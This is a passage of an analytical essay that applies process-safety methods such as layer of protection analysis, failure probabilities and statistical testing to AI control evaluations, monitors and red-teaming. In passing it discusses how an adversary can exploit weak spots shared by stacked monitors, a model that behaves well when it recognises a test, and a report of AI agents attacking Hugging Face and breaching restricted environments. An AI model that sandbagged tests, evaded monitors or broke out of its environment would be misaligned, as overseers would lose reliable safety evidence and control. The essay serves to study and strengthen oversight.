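Three of the methods take relatively few resources to add to current models: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that these three share five of the seven failure modes, mostly because all three modify a model already trained on large amounts of text. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously elsewhere.

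They find one promising pair, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, and doesn't depend on people's ability to judge difficult answers. Each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, but dangerous generalisation could defeat both.

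These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory. A mark in their table means that a condition could defeat a method, not how likely that condition is, so nobody can calculate a beta factor from the table. The table also contradicts the text in places. For example, it marks iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both.

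The analysis also leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that work after training. In a LOPA, training a model to behave well would lower the demand rate rather than any layer's PFD, and it doesn't count toward the score in a control evaluation. The main lesson for monitoring is that methods built on the same foundation, as the cheapest ones usually are, probably share weaknesses.

### Numbers for agent safeguards

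Several works from 2026 give numbers for combined safeguards. Darapaneni and colleagues multiply the shares that each safeguard misses. For one class of harmful request, they assume that the model refuses 60%, an input check stops 70% and an output check stops 50%, so the share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%.

They state that the rates are illustrative and that the formula assumes independence. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 30% would get through. A simulation of 2,000 requests per class agreed with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points, but it used the same assumed rates, so it checks the algebra, not whether real layers fail independently.

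The calculation can still reveal a missing layer. In this example, the model and both checks let through every request for a document the user isn't allowed to see, and only the document's access control stops them. LOPA would count only one of the four safeguards.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, divide the probability of catastrophe without controls by the probability with them, which gives a ratio similar to LOPA's risk reduction factor. They multiply the ratios for separate controls only as an approximation, and say that an analyst must model overlapping controls jointly to avoid counting the same benefit twice.

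For a warehouse robot, the overall factor is about 1.5, far below the 10 that SIL 1 requires. The inputs are default values that experts assigned, so the low factor doesn't show that the robot's controls are poor. The robot's final risk score, 2,563,283, has seven digits, but nobody measured its inputs. Karim and colleagues say that readers should use such scores only for comparisons.

Bensalem and colleagues avoid assuming independence. Their example is a care-home robot with three layers, which check its plan against its instructions, check that it is approved for its surroundings, and control its movements. They assume success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92.

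The robot is safe only if all three layers work, so shared failures make it safer, whereas they make the tank less safe. The robot's safety probability is lowest, at 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.77, if the failures never coincide, and highest, at 0.90, if they coincide as much as possible. If any one layer could prevent the accident alone, overlap would be harmful, raising the probability that all three fail from 0.0004 under independence to as much as 0.05. An analyst therefore has to know whether one working layer is enough before deciding whether correlation is good or bad.

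Bensalem and colleagues label their figures illustrative, though they chose them with published results for other systems in mind. The assumed rates of joint failure contradict the assumed conditional probabilities, so two formulas that should both give the exact safety probability produce 0.826 and 0.857. They present a third formula as a lower limit, but it is actually an upper limit. It gives 0.830, which is higher than the first of those two results.

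### Measurements of joint failure

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that seven safeguards for an AI model did not fail independently, and that accounting for the difficulty of each test case removed 71% of the association between failures within one group of safeguard pairs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a set of layers failed together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicted, and finds a similar association between AI judges. Neither paper could establish what caused the association.

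Difficulty can create a correlation even if the layers have no parts in common. Let f(x) and g(x) be the two layers' failure probabilities on demands of kind x, with p(x) as before. If the layers fail independently within each kind, then

P(both fail) = sum over x of p(x) × f(x) × g(x)

The probability that both layers fail is larger than the product of their PFDs whenever the layers tend to fail on the same kinds of demand. Darapaneni and colleagues partly avoid this problem by multiplying separately for each class of request, but some requests within a class may still be harder than others for every layer.

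### When an opponent picks the case

In the earlier example, a check with one weak spot misses 0.1% of common actions and 90% of a rare kind that makes up 0.1% of demands. The developer adds a second check with the same PFD, and the two fail independently within each kind of action. The second check might have the same weak spot or a different, equally rare one.

| | Same weak spot | Different weak spots |
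|---|---|---|
| PFD of each check | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |
| Product of the two PFDs | 0.0000036 | 0.0000036 |
| Actual joint failure, accidental demands | 0.00081 | 0.0000028 |
| Joint failure on the worst kind of demand | 0.81 | 0.0009 |
| Safety score | 0.19 | 0.9991 |

For accidents, multiplying the checks' failure probabilities slightly overestimates the chance of joint failure if their weak spots differ, and underestimates it by a factor of about 225 if they coincide. That error is serious, but two checks would still fail together on fewer than one in a thousand accidental demands.

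An opponent who knows about a shared weak spot gets past both checks 81% of the time. The two PFDs are the same in both columns, so the developer can't use them to tell which situation applies.

Lower PFDs would not solve this. Suppose a system has ten layers that fail only on one kind of demand, which defeats all ten and makes up one in a million demands. Each layer has a PFD of 0.000001, lower than the standard for safety functions allows anyone to claim. Multiplying the ten PFDs gives 10^(−60), but an opponent who can produce that kind of demand succeeds every time.

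A PFD does limit how often a layer can fail on common kinds of demand. No single term p(x) × f(x) in the average can exceed the PFD, so f(x) is at most the PFD divided by p(x). If a check has a PFD of 0.0019, it misses at most 1.9% of any kind that makes up a tenth of demands. For kinds that make up less than 0.19% of demands, this limit is above 1, so the check could miss every one.

Data on how often layers fail together by accident have the same problem. When two checks share a weak spot and one fails on an accidental demand, the other also fails about 43% of the time. That rises to 90% when an opponent exploits the weak spot. A beta factor estimated from accident records could therefore be far too low for an attack.

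### Scoring the whole system

Separate safety scores for the layers are more useful against an opponent than PFDs, but they still leave a wide range of possible scores for the combination. Each of the two checks has a safety score of 0.1. If neither interferes with the other, the pair is at least as safe as the better check, so it scores at least 0.1. If the checks also fail independently within each kind of demand, the pair scores at least 0.19. With different weak spots, the pair's true score is 0.9991, which can't be worked out from the two separate scores.

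A test of the whole system can distinguish the two situations. The red team attacks both checks together, and if it finds a shared weak spot, the score falls to 0.19.

A whole-system test accounts only for shared failures that are present during the test. If the servers stay up and the reviewers are fresh, the score won't reflect outages or reviewers who have stopped reading their alerts. It also won't reflect a shared weakness that the red team misses.

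The drawback is that nobody can divide the score among the layers. The second check raises the safety score from 0.1 to 0.19 if the first check has the same weak spot, and from 0.1 to 0.9991 if the first has a different one. An analyst can't enter a single value for the second check on a worksheet, because its contribution depends on the other layers.

Testers can measure that contribution by removing one layer and testing again. But five safeguards can form 31 combinations, and the strongest attack on one combination may not be the strongest on another, so testers need to search for attacks on each combination separately.

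For the same reason, a developer can't apply the score to another system. A PFD doesn't fully transfer either. Bridges and colleagues warn that a relief valve performs very differently in clean gas than in acid. But an engineer at a new site can start from a published figure for the valve and adjust it, whereas a company that buys one of the two classifiers learns little from the safety score of the system it came from.

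Updating the underlying model causes a similar problem, even for layers scored separately. Bensalem and colleagues say developers must then re-estimate the layer probabilities, even if the design stays the same.

A developer could combine the two approaches by following LOPA's treatment of the shut-off with one logic unit, in which the analyst treats everything that shares parts as a single function. Classifiers from the same base model and the team that reads their alerts would get one combined score. Only a safeguard that depends on none of them could get separate credit. Bensalem and colleagues suggest something similar for the robot, whose movement controls could use a model of physical motion that shares nothing with the language model. Even then, multiplying is valid against an opponent only if the two safeguards fail independently on the case the opponent selects.

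## Usefulness, false alarms and the cost of protection

Control evaluations also report a usefulness score, which measures how much work the AI still gets done with the safeguards in place. This second score is needed because a developer could get a perfect safety score by never running the AI. Having a person approve every action might earn almost as high a safety score, but the agent would spend most of its time waiting.

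### Why testers measure an honest AI

If M again stands for the safeguards, the usefulness score is

U = average task performance when the AI behaves honestly, under M

Performance might mean the share of programming tasks that an agent completes correctly. If the agent completes 80% of its tasks correctly without safeguards, and a classifier wrongly stops one in twenty of those, the usefulness score is 0.76. A tester could also report usefulness as 95% of the performance without safeguards, so readers need to know which version a score uses.

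These runs use an honest AI because that is the case in which the developer wants the AI's work. If the red team controlled the AI in these runs too, it could make the AI refuse every task, and any set of safeguards would score zero for usefulness.

M has to be the same for both scores. Otherwise a developer could measure safety with a strict classifier and usefulness with a lenient one, and report a combination of scores that neither classifier achieves.

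The safety score depends only on the strongest attack, while the usefulness score is an average over ordinary tasks, weighted by how often each kind comes up. That makes the usefulness score more like a PFD than the safety score is. A developer can estimate it from everyday records, and it changes when the work changes. For example, a classifier that rarely interrupts a web designer might constantly interrupt a security company, whose honest work looks suspicious.

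Small false-alarm rates also add up over long tasks. If a check has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking each action, about 10% of tasks with 100 actions and 63% of tasks with 1,000 actions will contain at least one false alarm. A false alarm may not ruin the task, because the agent may find another acceptable way to finish.

### Trips when nothing is wrong

Process engineers have a similar problem with equipment that shuts a plant down for no reason. Hauge and colleagues describe two main functions of a safety system: to stop the process when it is unsafe and to keep it running when it is safe. PFD covers only the first. To measure how well a system keeps the process running, they use the spurious trip rate, the average number of times per year that the safety system activates without a demand. For example, a gas detector might raise an alarm when there is no gas.

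Engineers call a fault that causes a false trip a "safe failure" because it leaves the process shut down. The same fault can be safe or dangerous depending on the design. Losing hydraulic pressure is dangerous if a shut-off valve needs that pressure to close, but it causes a false trip if the valve needs the pressure to stay open.

False trips reduce production and availability, which here means the share of time the plant is able to produce. A plant that has two false trips a year and takes a day to recover from each has an availability of about 99.5%. Availability is probably the closest industrial counterpart to the usefulness score, though usefulness also covers quality. An agent can run all day and still write worse code because a check has blocked the best approach.

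Designers can often reduce failures on demand by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Suppose a tank has several level sensors that fail independently. Each has a PFD of 0.01 with yearly tests and sends one false signal every ten years. The owner has to decide how many sensors must report a high level before the flow stops.

| Sensors that must report a high level | PFD of the sensors | False trips |
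|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | One in 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.00013 | One in 5 years |
| Both of two | 0.02 | Almost none |
| Any two of three | 0.0004 | Almost none |

("Almost none" assumes that staff repair a sensor soon after it sends a false signal.)

Someone who looked only at PFD would stop the flow when either of two sensors detects a high level. Because false trips also cost money, an owner might well buy a third sensor and stop the flow only when at least two detect a high level.

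The same choice arises when two classifiers monitor a coding agent. Blocking an action when either classifier flags it catches more dangerous actions, but nearly doubles the false alarms if the two rarely flag the same safe action. Blocking only when both flag it removes most of the false alarms, but lets through every dangerous action that either one misses.

### When a false trip is dangerous

A shutdown costs money in lost production, and restarting a plant can be more dangerous than running it. Bridges and colleagues say that some companies ask what safety integrity level (SIL) a new function needs without first asking whether the risk is already tolerable or whether there is a better way to lower it. Bridges and colleagues say this leads to a "huge over-specification" of safety functions and to many needless shutdowns, which waste money and raise the risk of an accident during restart.

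One example is a boiler supplied as a complete unit. Its highest-risk scenario was lighting the burner while the operator stood in front of the furnace. Every false trip would send the operator back there to relight the burner. Moving the operator's station away from the furnace lowers the risk without adding anything that can trip.

The restart risk can cancel the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose a new shut-off would reduce the frequency of a furnace explosion from one in 10,000 years to one in 100,000, or 0.00009 fewer explosions a year. Suppose it also causes one false trip, and therefore one restart, every two years. If one restart in 10,000 ends in an explosion, the false trips add 0.00005 explosions a year, which cancels more than half of the reduction. If one restart in 5,000 does, they add 0.0001 a year, and the plant is slightly more dangerous than it was without the shut-off. The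 shut-off's PFD would be the same in both cases, and the analyst would find the problem only by listing start-up as a separate scenario.

Interrupting a coding agent can do harm in a similar way. If a classifier stops an agent halfway through moving a database, the database may end up in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started. A usefulness score would include that harm only if the testers check what unfinished tasks leave behind.

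### A fixed target or an open choice

Some of LOPA's originators wanted it partly to avoid unnecessary safeguards. In the mid-1990s, early standards would have required a minimum SIL for any accident of a given severity, largely regardless of the other layers of protection a plant already had. With LOPA, engineers could show that those layers were enough.

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the company sets a tolerable accident frequency, and the engineers look for an economical way to meet it. Once the plant meets that target, LOPA gives no reason to spend more on protection.

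Testers running control evaluations usually don't set a target. They plot each set of safeguards as a point, with safety on one axis and usefulness on the other, and let the developer choose. Here is an invented example for one coding agent.

| Arrangement | Safety score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Lenient classifier | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Strict classifier | 0.95 | 0.75 |
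| Weaker AI model, no classifier | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A person approves every action | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| AI not used | 1 | 0 |

The developer can rule out the weaker model because the strict classifier scores higher on both safety and usefulness. Each remaining option is the most useful one at its level of safety.

LOPA's rule would decide the choice by setting a minimum safety score, but somebody has to choose that minimum, and a change of 0.01 can make a large difference. The developer picks the strict classifier if the minimum is 0.95, but at 0.96 a person has to approve every action and the usefulness score falls by a third.

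The developer could instead put a price on failure. Let K be the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that the AI attacks, in units where a usefulness score of 1 is worth 1. If an attack is unlikely, the value of an arrangement is roughly

U − K × (1 − S)

The strict classifier is better than the lenient one when K is above about 0.9. Human approval is better than the strict classifier only when K is above 12.5, and above about 17 the developer shouldn't use the AI at all. A developer who is sure only that K is between 1 and 12 can still confidently choose the strict classifier. But K depends on the probability of an attack, which neither score measures, and a developer who can only narrow K to between 0.1 and 100 can't use the plot to choose among these options.

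British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, however expensive it would be to reduce, and risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the owner must add safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth.

Suppose the risk of an explosion that would kill five people lies between the limits. A new safeguard that reduces the explosion's frequency from one in 10,000 years to one in 100,000 prevents 0.00045 deaths a year on average. If the owner values preventing a death at £2 million, the safeguard is worth £900 a year. If it cost £2,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it, because ALARP deliberately favours safety when weighing costs against benefits. At £200,000 a year the owner could refuse,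 although there is no fixed ratio of cost to benefit above which refusal is allowed.

For the coding agent, ALARP might mean a minimum safety score of 0.9, which rules out the lenient classifier no matter how useful it is. The developer would then have to justify stopping at the strict classifier by showing that 0.25 points of usefulness is far too much to lose for a gain of 0.02 points of safety, which again depends on K.

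### A thousand alerts a day

The safety of human review depends on how much the reviewers have to read, but a plot like this shows it as a single point with a fixed safety score.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and a classifier flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. This produces about 1,000 false alerts a day. Reading them at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, so the company needs about 12 people working through false alerts for seven hours a day, including weekends.

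If the company employs fewer reviewers, some alerts go unread. Suppose the reviewers pick alerts at random from each day's thousand, discard the rest, and recognise a real alert 90% of the time when they read it. That rate matches the PFD of 0.1 that LOPA usually allows for a person responding to an alarm.

| Review hours available per day | Share of alerts read | Real PFD of the human layer |
|---|---|---|
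| 83 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 60 | 72% | 0.35 |
| 40 | 48% | 0.57 |
| 20 | 24% | 0.78 |

With 40 hours, the real PFD is 1 − 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.57, so the layer reduces risk by a factor of less than two. An analyst who took the usual 0.1 from a list would underestimate the PFD by almost a factor of six, even though the reviewers' skill is unchanged.

Keeping the unread alerts for later doesn't help much. A team that can read 480 alerts a day falls behind by 520 a day. After two weeks it has about 7,300 waiting, so a new alert takes another 15 days to reach the front of the queue. The reviewers eventually read every alert, but far too late to stop a deletion, and a layer that acts after the accident gets no credit in LOPA.

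The team could also hurry, but 40 hours divided among 1,000 alerts leaves 2.4 minutes for each, and reviewers who rush will miss more real alerts. Reviewers also get used to false alarms. With one real alert a day, a reviewer who dismissed everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time. If reviewers recognized 50% of real alerts instead of 90%, the PFD would be 0.5 even with enough staff to open every alert.

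Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a human response until the company has validated and documented it, though they say people still disagree about how detailed and frequent the tests should be. Alert reviewers should be tested at their normal workload, because a drill with one alert on a quiet afternoon would measure the 90% but not the effect of the queue.

Reducing false alarms helps more than hiring. At a rate of 0.01% there would be 100 alerts a day, which one person could read in a little over eight hours. The company could reach that rate by making the classifier less sensitive, at the risk of missing more real attacks. Or it could leave the classifier as it is and add a second automated check that looks at each alert more closely. If the second check dismissed 95% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones, the reviewers would have about 50 alerts a day, which would take about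 four hours. Together, the second check and the reviewers would fail about 15% of the time, compared with 57% for the overloaded team alone.

The figure of 1,000 alerts is plausible. AI News reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts in a system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents, and that they went to human reviewers. Many came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity. This is a running total rather than a daily one, so reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, though a whole conversation may need more than five minutes.

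### What 20% of compute pays for

An automated second check uses computing instead of reviewers' time. In at least one public estimate, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) being monitored. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful and expensive automated investigators.

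Monitoring takes 20 units of compute for every 100 used to run the monitored models. A company with a fixed supply of 100 units can therefore use only about 83 to run the models, so they do 17% less work. The overhead applies only to monitored inference, so if that were a third of the company's computing, monitoring would add about 7% to the total.

The estimate is an average, and OpenAI says the compute overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson says the figure reflects internal research. It could be quite different for a company that monitors customers' agents.

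A usefulness score can leave out the compute that safeguards use. If testers don't limit that compute, a monitor that never interferes with the agent leaves the score unchanged, however much it uses. To account for this compute, testers would have to give the agent and its monitor a shared compute budget.

The 20% also leaves out the staff who answer alerts and the work that stops when they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It doesn't include the wider effort to secure OpenAI's research systems, which the company says has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

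OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published the 20% estimate. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes a later 11-day pause, ending on 1 October, in training the company's most advanced models. A training programme stopped by both pauses would have lost 25 days, or about 7% of a year, so its availability for the year could be no higher than 93%.

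A process engineer would not count these pauses as spurious trips, because they followed real incidents and doubts about the safeguards, but would count them as lost production. Monitoring accounts for only part of the loss, since much of the delay came from rebuilding the isolated environments in which the models run. Some of the lost work was safety and alignment research, which also had to move to the new environments, although OpenAI gave it priority.

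## How much testing each number needs

Testing also takes computing and staff time, and the amount a developer needs grows quickly as the claimed probability of failure gets smaller.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose a safeguard works in all n trials, and the testers want to claim that it fails less than a fraction p of the time. If it really failed with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The testers choose n so that this chance is no more than 5%:

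(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, this gives 2.996 ÷ 0.01005 = 298.1, so they need 299 trials.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | SIL band that starts below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 4 |

For small p, it takes about 3/p tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a safeguard's probability of failure on demand is below p. The 95% means that a safeguard with a failure probability of p or higher would pass that many tests in a row at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance that the safeguard is good enough.

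The trial counts in the table assume no failures. To allow one failure and still claim 0.01, testers need 473 trials, and they must decide this before they start. A safeguard's true failure probability must also be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true probability is 0.005, half the limit, the safeguard gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.001, it passes 74% of the time.

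The usefulness score needs less testing because measuring it doesn't require ruling out a rare event. If an agent completes 76% of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and with 1,000 tasks it is under 3.

The table holds only if the trials are independent, they come from the real demand profile, and the system stays the same throughout. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) adds a fourth condition, that the oracle (the person or system that decides whether a trial was a failure) is never wrong. All four conditions are hard to satisfy for an AI safeguard.

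### Trials that pass or fail together

Ten slight variations of one attack may provide little more evidence than one trial. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which a failure on one trial makes failure on the next more likely. The table below applies its formula to a safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

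| Chance that one failure follows another | Chance of passing 299 trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent trials) | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 22% | About 590 |
| 90% | 73% | About 2,960 |
| 100% | 99% | No number is enough |

In the last row, every trial has the same result, so the testers learn no more from a million trials than from one.

A very long clean record can even be a bad sign. An assessor might be 95% sure that a system fails once in 20,000 demands and that the tests would reveal it, and give the other 5% to the possibility that the system fails once in 1,000 demands but the tests never show it. A run of 100,000 clean tests has a probability of about 0.7% in the first case and is certain in the second. By Bayes's rule, the run lowers the assessor's confidence in the better system from 95% to 11%. Salako and Zhao prove more generally that if the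 assessor allows any chance that the trials are positively correlated, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs rises at first as clean tests accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero.

The example is a nuclear protection system, but the same reasoning applies to an AI model that recognises a test and behaves well because of it. All the trials then pass for a reason that won't apply once the model is deployed. Having a red team choose the attacks avoids only part of this problem, because when an attack depends on the model's skill, a model that holds back during the test makes the safeguards look better than they are.

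### A red team chooses its trials

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) says that engineers can't use tests of a program in one environment to predict its reliability in another, because they have no way to compare how demanding the two environments are.

To estimate a PFD, testers draw demands at random in the proportions expected in use. If 299 such demands produce no failure, the claim that the PFD is below 0.01 covers all kinds of demand together, including kinds that didn't come up. A red team instead picks attacks that look promising. If the safeguards stop one attack 299 times out of 299, the testers can say that this attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, but they can't say anything about attacks they didn't try.

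The difference matters even among attacks that the red team tried. Suppose it tries ten attacks 30 times each, and the safeguards stop all 300 attempts. The average success rate of the ten attacks is then below 1%, with 95% confidence. But the strongest attack had only 30 chances to succeed, so its success rate could be as high as 9.5%. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes 299 trials of each attack, or 2,990 in total. With 100 attacks, it takes 29,900. Estimating a safety score can therefore take many times more trials than estimating a PFD of the same size, and the score still covers only the attacks tested.

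Another option is to treat each red team as one trial. If 29 separate teams all failed to find a successful attack, the chance that the next comparable team would find one is below 10%. Unlike the other calculations, this one covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But 29 teams would be expensive, and the result would only support a claim at the weak end of SIL 1. The method also assumes that a hostile AI resembles another team from the same population, which is doubtful.

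Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why deployment can expose failures that testing missed. Users may collectively put more effort into finding weaknesses than the evaluators did, and an input can be too rare to come up in testing but common enough to occur in use. For example, an evaluation of 10,000 random actions has a 1% chance of including an input that occurs once in a million actions, but a company whose agents take a million actions a day should expect one about once a day.

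### Two opposite errors in a worst case

A red team that misses the strongest attack reports a safety score that is too high, and extra trials of the attacks it knows won't correct this.

Chance produces an error in the other direction. Suppose a red team tries ten attacks 20 times each, and all ten truly succeed 10% of the time, so the safety score for these attacks is 0.9. Each attack succeeds twice on average, but some will succeed more often by chance. In about three out of four such tests, at least one attack succeeds four or more times. The highest count averages 4.2 out of 20, or 21%. A tester who reports only the most successful attack's result will therefore give an average safety score of 0.79 instead of 0.9.

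This error shrinks with more runs per attack. At 200 runs each, the highest of the ten success rates would average about 13%. The error grows if the tester spreads the same number of runs over more attacks. If the red team used its 200 runs to try 100 attacks twice each, there would be a 63% chance that at least one attack succeeded both times, giving it a measured success rate of 100%. Trying more attacks lowers the chance of missing a strong one, but it also makes the top result less reliable.

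The remedy is to run the winning attack again and report only the new result. In the example, the new runs would give 10% on average. If the attacks really differ in strength, the first-round winner may not be the strongest, so the score after the retest is, if anything, slightly too high.

The two errors partly offset each other, but not reliably. If the red team never tried an eleventh attack that succeeded half the time, the true score would be 0.5. The lucky result would lower the reported score from 0.9 to 0.79, which is still far too high.

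Safety reviews in other fields have also struggled with dangers that nobody listed. Clymer and colleagues recommend that a third party write a "risk case" arguing that the AI system is unsafe, and that the evaluator read it alongside the developer's safety case. They want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case. This gives somebody outside the company a reason to look for attacks the developer didn't list.

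### Updates restart the count

When a developer fixes a weakness found in testing, the result is, strictly speaking, a new system with zero clean trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse this could make the program. The only way they see to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

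A company that can run 100 red-team trials a day and updates its classifier every two weeks gets 1,400 trials of each version. Even if the classifier never fails in those trials and they all use the same attack, the lowest failure probability the company can claim is about 0.002. To claim 0.0001, it would have to keep the classifier unchanged for about 300 days, which is risky because attackers and users may find something new in that time.

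Discarding all the earlier evidence seems too harsh when an update is small. Engineers often argue that a new version is at least as good as the old one and should inherit its record. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) derives cautious limits by combining this kind of argument with test results. The developer still has to justify the claim that the new version is at least as good. An improved average wouldn't justify carrying over the old safety score, because a classifier can get better at catching common dangerous actions and worse at catching a rare kind, as in the earlier example of a check with one weak spot.

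Fixing faults also improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini report data from tests of a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

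### How far testing can go

Testing cannot show that aircraft software meets its limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, according to two papers published in 1993.

Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who knows nothing about the software and watches it run for a time t₀ without a failure. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

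t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so the software has an even chance of lasting as long again. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another billion hours, an observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge can shorten this only if it is very strong. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours can conclude that the software has an even chance of lasting a million only if they more or less believed it before starting.

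In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to see one failure in software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

They allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If an aircraft system receives ten inputs a second and each test lasts a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.14 million years. If the system receives one input a month and each test is equally quick, testing takes 16 days.

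Some AI safeguards might fit this exception, because deliberate attacks may be rare in use and testers can run many at once. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses an illustrative limit of one catastrophe in 10 million years. If we assume one attack a year, testers would need about 30 million trials of the strongest attack without a failure. At a minute per trial, 1,000 copies running at once could finish in three weeks.

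*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their earlier paper, says that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, which makes other doubts more important. These include whether the test environment behaves like the real one and whether the oracle correctly identifies failures. An oracle that misses half of all failures at random doubles the number of trials needed, from 299 to 598 for a claimed probability of failure on demand of 0.01. If the oracle never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it. AI evaluations often rely on another AI model as the oracle, and that model may have the same blind spots as the safeguard.

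Other writers have cited the 1993 paper as showing that testing cannot prove a PFD below a fixed limit, often 0.0001 or 0.00001. Littlewood and Strigini reject this, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

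### What a prior belief adds

Testers usually know something about a system before the first trial, and experts may have good reason to think it is reliable, perhaps because of how its makers built it. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this belief with test results and assumes the worst about everything the experts didn't specify.

Bishop and colleagues need only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the PFD is below 0.0005". Call the doubt x, here 0.01, and the claimed limit y, here 0.0005. The most pessimistic belief that fits the statement puts the whole 1% on a system that always fails, and the other 99% on a PFD of exactly 0.0005. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

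x + y − xy = 0.01 + 0.0005 − 0.000005 ≈ 0.0105

The doubt contributes 20 times as much as the claim. Similarly, an expert who is 95% confident that a PFD is below 0.001 can safely use only a PFD of about 0.05 in further calculations.

Trials without a failure quickly improve the worst-case estimate, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. The expert still has to assume the worst, but the worst system that could plausibly have passed every trial gets better as the number of trials grows. So even if the system is one of the unlucky ones, it can't be very bad (Strigini 2023).

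| Clean demands | Cautious PFD, expert 99% sure of 0.0005 | Cautious PFD, expert 90% sure of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.1005 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0268 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0042 |
| 50 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The result is a single probability that an analyst can use in a LOPA, unlike a statement of 95% confidence. But it depends more on the expert's initial judgment than on the trials. Fifty trials without a failure only rule out a failure probability above about 0.06, a hundred times the figure in the table. More trials without a failure can't bring the cautious PFD below the expert's initial 0.0005 unless the expert also thinks there is some chance that the system has no faults. An expert can't think that about a classifier already known to miss things.

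One source of 99% confidence in an AI safeguard could be the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini use the standard result that after n successes in n attempts, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten reliable safeguards from the same developer, with no failures, would justify about 92% confidence that the next one is reliable, and 99% would take 98 of them. No developer has a record like that with AI safeguards, and a new model may differ too much from the old ones to count as similar.

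The method also gives a cautious answer only for the quantity it was designed to estimate. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the cautious PFD for one demand to calculate the chance of surviving many, because the most pessimistic belief is different for each question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) directly derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure, which are closer to what a developer wants to know about a whole deployment.

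The regulator relaxed the required PFD for the software at the Sizewell B reactor to 0.001. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported the original figure, and the regulator accepted 0.001 mainly because of how the makers had produced and analysed the program. Testers ran the software on a large, statistically representative set of demands only after the reactor was licensed, and the results supported the 0.001 figure with high confidence.

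### After approval

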